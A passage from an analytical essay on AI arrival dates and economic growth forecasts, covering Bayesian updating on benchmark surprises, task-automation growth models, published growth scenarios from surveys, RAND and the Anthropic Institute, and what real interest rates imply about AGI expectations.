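Todd's October 2026 comparison is more favorable to company leaders. He finds that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Reading the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate. Todd says he underestimated progress too. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September 2026. He thinks his main mistake was expecting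 the faster progress since 2024 to slow halfway back to the older trend. He adds that nearly everyone was right about the economy, where AI has not yet had a large effect on output or employment.

Todd's rule of thumb is hard to apply to longer forecasts. Demis Hassabis now says that AGI is two to three years away. If the events leaders promise arrive up to a year late, AGI is two to four years away, but if they take up to three times as long as promised, it could be nine years away. Both rules give a maximum of 18 months for a six-month promise, so such promises can't show which rule to use.

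### How far a miss should move a date

A forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks did not necessarily predict too late a date for AGI. Developers target benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise their company's score on SWE-bench. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree about how much benchmarks reveal, which is a large part of why Erdil's date for AGI is decades later than Lifland's.

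A calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose a forecaster is torn between a fast view and a slow view of AI, and gives the fast view a weight of 30%. Then an AI passes a milestone in mathematics much sooner than she expected. She had given this a 25% chance of happening so soon if the fast view is right and a 5% chance if the slow view is right, which makes 11% overall (0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5%). By Bayes' rule, the fast view's new weight is its share of that 11%:

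(0.3 × 25%) / 11% = 68%.

Now suppose she thinks success in mathematics is weak evidence about AGI, and had given the milestone a 13% chance on the fast view and 10% on the slow one. The overall chance is still about 11%, so she is just as surprised, but the fast view's weight rises only to 36%.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Fast view | Slow view | Before the milestone | After, if it says a lot about AGI | After, if it says little |
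|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 3% | 13% | 25% | 14% |
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 25% | 44% | 28% |
| 2040 | 75% | 20% | 37% | 58% | 40% |
| 2045 | 84% | 33% | 48% | 68% | 51% |
| 2050 | 90% | 47% | 60% | 76% | 62% |

Her median moves from late 2046 to early 2038 in the first case, more than eight years earlier, and to mid-2045 in the second, little more than a year earlier. The size of the change depends on how much likelier the milestone was under one view than under the other, not on how surprised she was.

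A second milestone should usually move her median less than the first, because the same models tend to pass both. If she treated another success as independent evidence, with a 25% chance on the fast view and 5% on the slow one, her median would fall from early 2038 to late 2034. But a model that has passed one hard mathematics test will probably pass the next whichever view is right. If she puts the chance of that at 90% on the fast view and 75% on the slow one, her median moves only to mid-2037.

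Counting every AI success separately can exaggerate how wrong forecasters were. In the 2022 tournament, one general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 3 in 100,000, which makes their failure look overwhelming because it treats the results as independent.

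The experts gave the Olympiad medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which gives someone who had trusted both groups equally a reason to favour the experts. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, so switching completely to the experts' view would bring that person's date forward by no more than 14 years. A larger shift would require concluding that both groups were wrong about AGI itself, which the test scores alone can't establish. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risks. The next batch of tournament questions, including the one about Nick Bostrom and AGI, resolves in 2030.

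## How an arrival date enters a growth forecast

AI that could do most human work might make the economy grow several times faster than it does now. Anyone forecasting output in 2070 therefore needs a view on whether such AI will arrive before then, and when. Some economic papers quote a published arrival date but don't use it. Others raise the growth rate in a year the economists pick, and a few use models that produce their own date.

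No growth forecast appears to have used Turchin and Denkenberger's 2061 date in any of these ways. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) came closest. It used the 2016 survey of AI researchers that the date comes from, but took probabilities from it rather than a year. The researchers' average answer gave about a 30% or a 60% chance, depending on how the survey framed the question, that AI able to automate all work would exist by 2080.

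### Dates quoted as motivation

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, cites the estimate from Müller and Bostrom's survey of an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to show that the subject deserves attention. Pueyo then presents a thought experiment about how firms would use superintelligence in an economy with few restraints on markets. Its one equation gives firms' retained earnings as output minus wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes. The equation doesn't include time, so changing the date from 2040 to 2140 would make the argument less urgent but wouldn't otherwise affect it.

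The economist Jakub Growiec relies more on timing. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024), he infers from past progress and economic incentives that transformative AI will most likely arrive in "one to four decades", or between 2034 and 2064. He argues that reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people alive today. This argument requires the date to be fairly near, but it works about equally well for 2035 and 2060.

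*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists arrival dates from 2027 to 2047, then replaces them with a single probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. A median of 2047 would become a 50% probability over 21 years, and a median of 2061 would become the same probability over 35 years. The paper's growth model measures time from the moment AI takes over the main economic and political decisions, whatever year that is.

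### Dates that switch the growth rate

A growth scenario needs specific years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) turns five published views of AI into yearly paths for world output per person, which has grown by about 2.07% a year since 1950. In the path based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, growth stays at that rate until the end of 2026, rises to 15% in 2027 and is 30% from 2028. In another, based on a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises in a straight line from 2.07% to 18% between 2026 and 2045.

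By 2050, output per person is about 490 times its 2025 level on Aschenbrenner's path and 15 times on Korinek and Suh's, compared with 1.7 times if the old trend continues. O'Neill and colleagues chose the exact years for Aschenbrenner's path, because he had said only that growth of 30% was possible by the end of the decade. Starting the acceleration two years later would still fit what he wrote but would lower the 2050 figure by nearly two-fifths. That matters little in a chart meant to show how widely opinions differ, but it makes the end points unsuitable to quote as forecasts.

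A simpler example shows what the date does. Suppose that world output grows by 2% a year until AGI arrives and by 10% a year afterwards. If AGI arrives in year *T*, output in 2070, compared with 2026, is

1.02^(*T* − 2026) × 1.10^(2070 − *T*).

| AGI arrives in | Years at 2% | Years at 10% | Output in 2070 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 9 | 35 | 34 |
| 2047 | 21 | 23 | 14 |
| 2061 | 35 | 9 | 4.7 |
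| Never | 44 | 0 | 2.4 |

Each year of delay in AGI's arrival replaces a year of 10% growth with a year of 2% growth, which makes output in 2070 about 7% lower. That 7% is a larger amount when AGI would otherwise have come early, because output in 2070 would have been higher. Moving the arrival date from 2035 to 2047 lowers 2070 output by 20 times the 2026 output, while the slightly longer move from 2047 to 2061 lowers it by nine times the 2026 output.

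A forecaster's expected output can differ from the output the formula gives for her middle arrival date. If she thinks 2035, 2047 and 2061 are equally likely, output in 2070 would be 34, 14 or 4.7 times the 2026 level, for an average of about 17, compared with 14 for the middle date alone. Arrival ten years earlier than expected multiplies 2070 output by 2.1, and arrival ten years later multiplies it by 0.47. If those two errors are equally likely, expected output is about 30% higher than if the expected date were certain.

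Her median output is still 14 times, the middle of the three results. A finance ministry that planned to spend the average would, more often than not, have less than it planned for. If she gives AGI never arriving the same chance as each of the dates, her average falls back to about 14.

The gap between the average and the middle case widens quickly as the growth rate after arrival rises. At 30% a year, the rate above which economists usually call growth explosive, the three dates give about 11,600, 630 and 21 times the 2026 level. The average is then about 4,100, more than six times the middle case, and almost 95% of it comes from the chance that AGI arrives in 2035. An average like this is a very poor guide to what the forecaster expects to happen.

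### Dates that come out of the model

Epoch AI's GATE model calculates the date of full automation rather than taking it as an input. Simulated investors decide how much to spend on chips and research, this spending raises effective compute, and effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automation then raises output, which pays for more chips. At the median settings, full automation arrives in 2034.

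Someone who expects full automation in 2061 can't enter that year in such a model. They would have to change other inputs until the model produced 2061, and they might not accept what those inputs imply. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, moving the date from 2034 to 2061 means that full automation needs 10¹⁵ times as much compute as the median settings assume, leaving aside the feedback from output to spending. If effective compute grew only 1.5-fold a year after 2034, the factor would be about 57,000. Models like GATE are useful partly because they show what else a person has to believe to expect a late date.

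A growth model can also derive the arrival date from wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, describes an economy in which firms could already build robots that do everything a worker does, but the robots cost too much. As ordinary equipment accumulates, workers become more productive and wages rise, until replacing workers with robots becomes profitable. If capital earns a third of income, firms start building robots once the equipment per worker is worth half the price of a robot.

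Suppose, for illustration, that a robot able to replace any worker costs $2 million, that equipment per worker is now worth $200,000, and that the switch to robots comes when it reaches $1 million. If equipment per worker grows by 2% a year, the switch comes in 81 years, in 2107. If the price of the robot also falls by 5% a year, the switch comes in about 2049. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation should happen eventually even without fast progress in AI, provided that such machines are possible at some price. The example suggests that this conclusion is little help in predicting the date, because changing one uncertain rate moves it by more than half a century.

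### Why one missing task can hold back growth

The 10% in the example was arbitrary. Growth theory provides some basis for choosing the rate after arrival, which depends mostly on whether machines help workers or replace them.

At present, machines mainly help workers. Davidson asks the reader to imagine handing out more and more good laptops. They make people more productive at first, but eventually everybody has one and further laptops sit unused. Economists call capital and labour complements when too little of one limits what the other can do. They call them substitutes when one can replace the other, so a shortage of workers no longer matters much if there are plenty of machines.

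Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to automation in a model that Trammell and Korinek set out. Output requires a long list of tasks, all complements. Machines can do a share *b* of them, and only people can do the rest. With *K* machines, *L* workers and a moderate degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of one-half), output is

*Y* = 1 / (*b*²/*K* + (1 − *b*)²/*L*),

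as long as there are enough machines for all the tasks they can do. The table gives output per worker, counting a worker with no machines as 1 and assuming that a machine does a task as fast as a person.

| Share of tasks machines can do | 10 machines per worker | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
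| 100% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | No limit |

When machines can do only half the tasks, going from ten machines per worker to a thousand adds barely a tenth to output, because people still do the other half at the old speed. At 99% automation, output still has a ceiling, but the economy needs an enormous number of machines to get near it. With only ten machines per worker, moving from 90% automation to 100% makes almost no difference to output. An AI that could do every task would therefore change output little at first if the chips and robots to run it were scarce.

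The model also links growth to the speed of automation. Automating a fixed set of tasks and then stopping raises output for a while, but growth then falls back. For lasting growth, machines have to keep taking over a steady fraction of the tasks people still do. With the same elasticity, and enough investment to keep up, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2% a year. Growth of 10% requires automating 4.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 30% requires about 12%. In this model, the jump from 2% to 10% in the worked example therefore requires automation to go nearly five times as fast and continue at that pace for decades, but it doesn't require AGI.

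### Machines that build machines

Once machines can do every task, labour stops being a limit and growth depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to build *A* new ones, people save a quarter of output to build more, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows at a yearly rate of 0.25 × *A* − 0.05. If *A* is 0.6, the economy grows by 10% a year, and if *A* is 1.4, it grows by 30%. Better technology raises *A*, so growth would keep getting faster as technology improved.

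Growiec and Prettner expect economic growth after full automation to approach the rate at which general-purpose computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. They don't use the much faster recent growth in compute for training the largest AI models. That seems right, because this growth has come partly from moving chips and money from other uses, which an entire economy can't do. But they assume that energy and other supplies keep up, so their range is closer to what the machines alone would allow than to a full forecast.

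Automated research could raise growth further. The size of the increase depends on how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, the same ratio used in the models of automated research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about one-third for the economy as a whole.

That is too low for automating research alone to set off an explosion. With a ratio of one-third and people still doing all the production, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from a third of the rate of population growth to a half. If the population grows by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. The temporary gain could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, and this capacity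 has been doubling every ten months.

The ratio could also be higher for AI researchers than for people. The average ability of human researchers seems to have fallen as research has expanded, but a company running copies of its best model wouldn't have that problem. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to about 0.6. The ratio may be as high as 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, where 1 is the threshold for an explosion driven by research alone. The two industry estimates are probably too high because they ignore what each industry borrows from others.

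A much lower ratio is enough if machines do both the research and the production. Technology then raises output, output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. In the version of the model that Trammell and Korinek take from Aghion, Jones and Jones, fully automated research accelerates without limit if the ratio is larger than the share of income that doesn't go to capital. That share is now about two-thirds, so a ratio of one-third falls well short. If machines replaced workers and natural resources were the only other input, with 5% of income, the ratio would only have to exceed 5%. This is a strong reason to think that automating factories, farms and building sites matters at least as much for growth as automating research, although AI forecasters write far more about research.

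### The argument from history

Davidson thinks AI could restart a feedback loop that accelerated economic growth for most of history. More output meant more food, so more people survived, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The loop broke because, from about 1880, people in richer countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. If a company can turn output into AI workers, the labour supply will again grow with output, and Davidson expects by default that growth will accelerate as it did before.

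The economist David Roodman fitted a model of this loop to output since 10,000 BC. Its median date for the first year of growth above 30% was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't accept this as a forecast, although it looks like independent support for the AI forecasts because no AI researcher's opinion went into it. The model assumes that population still rises with output, and it has predicted faster growth than the world has seen since 1960. He would trust it only if AI could replace human workers, so using Roodman's date first requires a forecast of when AI will be able to do that.

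It is also unclear how much of the past acceleration in growth came from the loop. Many economic historians see one large change around the Industrial Revolution instead of a smooth rise, and the data for earlier centuries are too poor to settle the matter. If there was a single jump, AI might still cause another, but it would be hard to predict its size from the past.

### Tasks that resist automation

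The task model contains the best-known objection to explosive growth. If the economy needs even one task that machines can't do, growth eventually depends on that task. People might insist on human carers, for example, however good the robots were. Davidson replies that firms may find ways to do without such tasks and that growth could be very fast for a time even if some remain.

The table supports the second part of his reply. With the moderate elasticity, going from 50% automation to 99% raises the ceiling on output 2,500-fold. If tasks were perfect complements, so that the slowest one determined output, the ceiling would still rise fifty-fold. Growing fifty-fold at 10% a year takes 41 years. A single task that can't be automated could therefore prevent unlimited growth without much affecting a forecast for 2070. A large group of such tasks would matter much more. If people still had to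 do 10% of the work, the ceiling would rise only 25-fold with the moderate elasticity, and five-fold with perfect complements.

New kinds of work could also keep people employed, as they have throughout the industrial era. Trammell and Korinek accept that forecasters who only count how fast AI is taking over existing tasks may underestimate how much is left to automate. But they also point out that people have a finite set of abilities, so a machine that had all of them could do new jobs as soon as they appeared.

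Growiec and Prettner count management and political decisions among the essential tasks. They argue that if people keep making these decisions, growth may rise but can't explode, because the speed of human decisions would limit the rest of the economy. Whether growth reaches 30% would then depend partly on how much control people were willing to give up, which can't be determined from estimates of AI's abilities.

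### Energy and materials

Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon. Owners of resources receive less than 5% of income, which suggests that resources aren't scarce yet. People also use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If resources kept a 5% share of income after full automation, a 1% yearly improvement in technology would support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital receives a third of income.

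The sunlight reaching Earth's surface carries about 5,000 times as much energy as people use. If energy use rose in step with output, people would need all of that sunlight after 89 years of growth at 10%, or after 32 years at 30%. In the 30% version of the worked example, with AGI in 2035, the economy would reach that point in about 2067. Its 11,600-fold output in 2070 would therefore require either much better energy efficiency or energy from elsewhere. The 34-fold output of the 10% version would use less than 1% of the sunlight.

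Pueyo argues that energy use would face a limit even with fusion or solar power from space, because all the energy people use ends up as heat and enough of it would warm the planet. He accepts that output could keep rising through online services that use few materials, but doubts that this would help most people much if food stayed scarce and became expensive. O'Neill and colleagues add that efficiency gains tend to increase total use, since cheaper production leads people to consume more. These are serious objections to treating output as a measure of welfare, but weaker objections to the claim that growth could be fast for a few decades, which may be possible even if the results are bad.

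### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments may restrict what AI can do, mines and power stations take years to build, and greater intelligence can't speed up some experiments. Davidson answers that people would have a huge incentive to remove such obstacles and that only one country would need to do so. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and some companies grow by 30% a year.

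These comparisons are weaker than they look. China grew quickly partly by adopting methods that richer countries had already worked out, and a fast-growing company can hire staff from slower ones. One permissive country would also take time to have a large effect on world output. If it started with 5% of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 2%, world growth would be only 3.4% at first, and the country's economy would take 12 years to become as large as the rest of the world's combined. Davidson calls the arguments on both sides speculative. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but says he spent very little time on the question.

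Slow adoption can have the same effect on output as a later arrival. If AGI arrives in 2035 and annual growth jumps immediately from 2% to 10%, output in 2070 is about 34 times its 2026 level. If growth instead climbs steadily to 10% over twenty years, output is about 16 times as high, the same as if growth had jumped to 10% in 2045. A forecaster who uses the date AI gains an ability as the date it affects growth is in effect assuming that adoption takes no time.

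The choice of survey question can matter even more. The same survey's date for the automation of every occupation is 2138. If that date replaces 2061 in the worked example, output in 2070 is 2.4 times the 2026 level, the same as if AGI never arrived.

Davidson estimates a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause it by a more than one in three chance that such AI does cause it if it arrives. He published this in 2021, and most forecasters now think AGI is much more likely this century. Replacing his 30% with the 80% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give to AGI before 2100 would raise the result to about 27%. But their definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and an economy in which people still had to do all the building, farming and nursing would have many bottlenecks.

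## What published growth forecasts assume about AI

Davidson estimated the chance of explosive growth at some point this century. Economists more often forecast a growth rate for a set period, and recent forecasts range from about 2% to 30% a year. The rate depends heavily on what each forecaster assumes about what AI will be able to do and how many people will use it.

Most of the numbers come from four sources. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists and four other groups, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built for the Anthropic Institute, which the AI company Anthropic runs. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND,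 compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects 14 official, academic and commercial estimates.

| Forecast | Period | Annual growth | AI progress assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | 2.5% in both | 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Karger and colleagues |
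| Economists, "rapid" scenario | 2025–29; 2045–49 | 3.3%; 3.5% | AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | Karger and colleagues |
| AI experts, "rapid" scenario | 2025–29; 2045–49 | 3.7%; 5.3% | The same | Karger and colleagues |
| Anthropic Institute, modest | Year to January 2030 | 2.4% | People use AI for 4% of all work | Korinek and colleagues |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | Year to January 2030 | 15.4% | People use AI for 30% of all work | Korinek and colleagues |
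| RAND, tool world | 2025–45 | 2.0% | AI never replaces a worker | Sytsma |
| RAND, agent world | 2025–45 | 4.6% (median) | Each AI worker at least matches an average person | Sytsma |
| Acemoglu | Ten years | 0.07 points extra (productivity) | AI takes over 4.6% of tasks | Cunningham |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | By 2035 | 30% (world) | Enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades | Cunningham |

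### Five groups, one modest forecast

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, of whom 69 were economists, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 were AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and respondents were paid.

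Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but businesses don't have to be using it yet.

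The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Part of the slow scenario may already be out of date. By February 2026, the best models had a 50% success rate on METR's tests for tasks that take people longer than a working day, although those tasks are more clearly defined than most freelance jobs.

Every group's median forecast for growth in 2025–29 was 2.4% or 2.5%. This was somewhat more optimistic than most of the official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, eight of nine of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. For the rapid scenario, in which AI is better than people at most work, the economists forecast growth of about 3.5%, less than the 4.06% that America averaged during the post-war boom between 1951 and 1973. The paper's summary gives a higher figure of "around 4%", which combines the economists' forecasts with those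 of the more optimistic AI experts.

### Why such capable AI adds so little

The low probability of rapid progress doesn't explain this. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Even if the economists had been certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast would have risen only to 3.3%.

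Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason. This explains the first period well, because that period ends before the scenario's deadline for the new abilities. Slow adoption has to account for much more in 2045–49. By the economists' median forecasts, output in 2050 is only 25% higher in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. If AI that capable would eventually triple output, an eighth of the gain would have arrived after twenty years.

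That is slow, but it has precedents. Economists at Goldman Sachs, whose estimate Cunningham includes, found that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, once half of businesses use the technology. A boom that followed this pattern would begin around 2050, just after the last date the survey covers. But unlike electric motors, the AI in the rapid scenario could speed up its own adoption.

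Bottlenecks alone explain less of the forecast. Even if tasks were perfect complements, AI would have to do only a fifth of all work to raise output by 25%. The economists also expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in the rapid scenario, instead of 58.3%, which would raise AI's share of the work to about a quarter. So bottlenecks can account for the forecast only if businesses leave most of AI's abilities unused, or can't get enough chips and robots to use them.

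Respondents may also have imagined weaker AI than the scenario described. Those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which would leave people doing most physical work. Some economists expected that unrest or large numbers of people leaving work would hold back growth. Respondents may also have been more cautious because the survey prominently displayed a chart of past growth rates next to the questions. Showing the chart to only half of them would have made it possible to measure its influence.

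The medians leave out considerable uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario and found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in 2045–49. But no group's median was close to 30%, the threshold for explosive growth.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, not about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. For growth in 2025–29, they attribute 16% of the variance in economists' forecasts to disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario will happen. Most of the remaining variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

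The comparison is less decisive than the ratio of 16 to 0.3 makes it look. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one. If two economists forecast different growth because one expects slow AI progress and the other expects moderate progress, the calculation counts their disagreement as one about economics. This could matter a lot, since the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that barely meets the description and superintelligence.

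A second sample supports the conclusion, though. Members of the LEAP panel who answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues start from assumptions about AI and calculate the growth that would follow. Their model covers only cognitive work and stops in 2030. They present the results as scenarios, without assigning them probabilities.

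Published growth forecasts depend mostly on three inputs: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and how much it raises productivity when they do.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
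| Economy-wide productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model's productivity figures are close to the product of the three inputs and labour's share of income (60%), if the gain on each task is expressed in logarithms. In the extreme scenario, that product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.6, or about 14%. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment in new capital.

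The 15.4% is growth at the steepest part of a transition. If people used AI for all cognitive work, with the same gain on each task, the multiplication would give about 30%, roughly twice the 2030 level. At the 2030 pace, the economy would reach that level in about two years. After that, faster growth could continue only if AI kept improving or spread to physical work.

The same multiplication can test whether slow adoption explains the economists' forecast. Suppose AI had the extreme scenario's abilities in 2030, but people used it for only 10% of the tasks it could affect, the share the model estimates for mid-2026. Productivity would rise by 2.4% instead of 14%, and GDP by perhaps 6%. The economists forecast annual growth of 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress, a difference that also adds about 6% to GDP over five years. Slow adoption can therefore fully account for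 their forecast up to 2030. For the late 2040s, they would have to assume that adoption stayed slow for another two decades.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then put the answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above its no-AI path by 2030, which implies average growth of about 3.7% a year over the five years to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth forecast directly, the answer was 2.4%. The later date or the model's assumptions may explain some of the difference, but the gap suggests that people don't fully connect what they expect from AI with what they expect from the economy.

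### Estimates that hold AI's abilities fixed

Ten of the 14 estimates in Cunningham's compilation put AI's contribution to annual growth at 1.5 percentage points or less. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some refer to GDP, some to output per worker and some to total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. The two largest, 18% and 30%, are total growth rates from models that lead to full automation, although the compilation lists them under "excess growth".

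Many of the low estimates in effect assume that AI will improve little or not at all. Daron Acemoglu's is the clearest case. He combines a 2023 estimate that AI could affect 20% of American tasks with another that businesses could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Since labour is only part of total costs, he estimates that productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

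Acemoglu's arithmetic is correct, but his estimate describes what businesses might gain from the AI of about 2023. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and cuts the labour needed for them by 55%. With those inputs, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of about 9%, thirteen times his own estimate. The gap between the most sceptical academic estimate and the Anthropic Institute's scenario is therefore largely due to their inputs, which gives some support to Cunningham's view of the disagreement.

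The low estimates also share inputs. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's framework with almost the same three numbers, and an estimate in a European Central Bank publication adapts that framework. The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses Acemoglu's 23% but lets cost savings grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. The four estimates' agreement on a few tenths of a percentage point or less a year is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

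### Tools and agents

RAND's model allows AI to improve and compares two scenarios that differ in whether AI can work alone. In the tool world, AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive but never replaces anyone. In the agent world, companies can use computing power to add AI workers and researchers, each at least as productive as an average person.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each world from 2025 to 2045. The agent world's economy grew faster than the tool world's by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year and a mean of 3.8. Its average GDP in 2045 was about 3.6 times the tool world's, but this average depends on a minority of simulations with explosive growth. By 2045, an economy growing at the agent world's median rate of 4.6% would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2.0%.

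The results depended most on how many AI workers a unit of computing power can run. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 because nobody knows the right value. In 2% of simulations, AI workers were so inefficient and chips so scarce that the tool world grew slightly faster.

The model also assumes that AI arrives early. AI workers are available from the start, and AI can begin to multiply itself between 2026 and 2030 in every simulation. The 2.6 points is therefore not a suitable forecast for 2025–45 for someone who expects AGI in 2047, because she doesn't expect the agent world to begin in that period.

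### Who has money at stake

Anthropic has the most obvious commercial interest, since it sells AI and is preparing to sell shares. Its institute's extreme scenario would suit investors, but it also includes 12% unemployment, which would be bad publicity. Goldman Sachs and the consulting firm McKinsey, both in Cunningham's compilation, have clients who want to invest in AI or use it. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, co-founded an AI company, though he has said that he doesn't personally expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

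The AI company staff in Karger and colleagues' survey also have a commercial interest in AI, and the group that includes them gave the highest growth forecasts for the rapid scenario. Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned about AI risk but has no product to sell, gave money to both that survey and RAND's project.

### What interest rates should show

Investors' beliefs about growth should affect interest rates, which gives a way to check forecasts against people who lose money when they are wrong. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that expecting either fast growth or extinction from AI should raise real interest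 rates, meaning rates after inflation. (Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors.)

The simplest version of the relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *p*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and nobody expects extinction, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Growth of 2% with an 8% yearly chance of extinction also gives 11%, so the rate alone can't show whether investors are hopeful or terrified.

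The Anthropic Institute's model leaves this relationship out. In its extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4% a year, but capital earns only 8.3%. With the values above, the equation would give a return of about 16%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including the relationship could raise the return substantially, and they plan to include it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in the online post that became their paper that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats the low rates as evidence for the first possibility, and adds that if transformative AI were coming, demand for money to build chip factories and power stations should push rates up further.

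How much this rules out depends on how confident investors would have to be before rates moved. We can apply the last section's example, in which growth jumps from 2% to 10% when AGI arrives, to a bond that runs from 2026 to 2056.

| What investors believe | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| AGI never arrives | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of AGI in 2035, otherwise never | 3.3% |
| 50% chance of AGI in 2035, otherwise never | 4.7% |
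| AGI certainly arrives in 2047 | 5.4% |
| AGI certainly arrives in 2035 | 8.6% |

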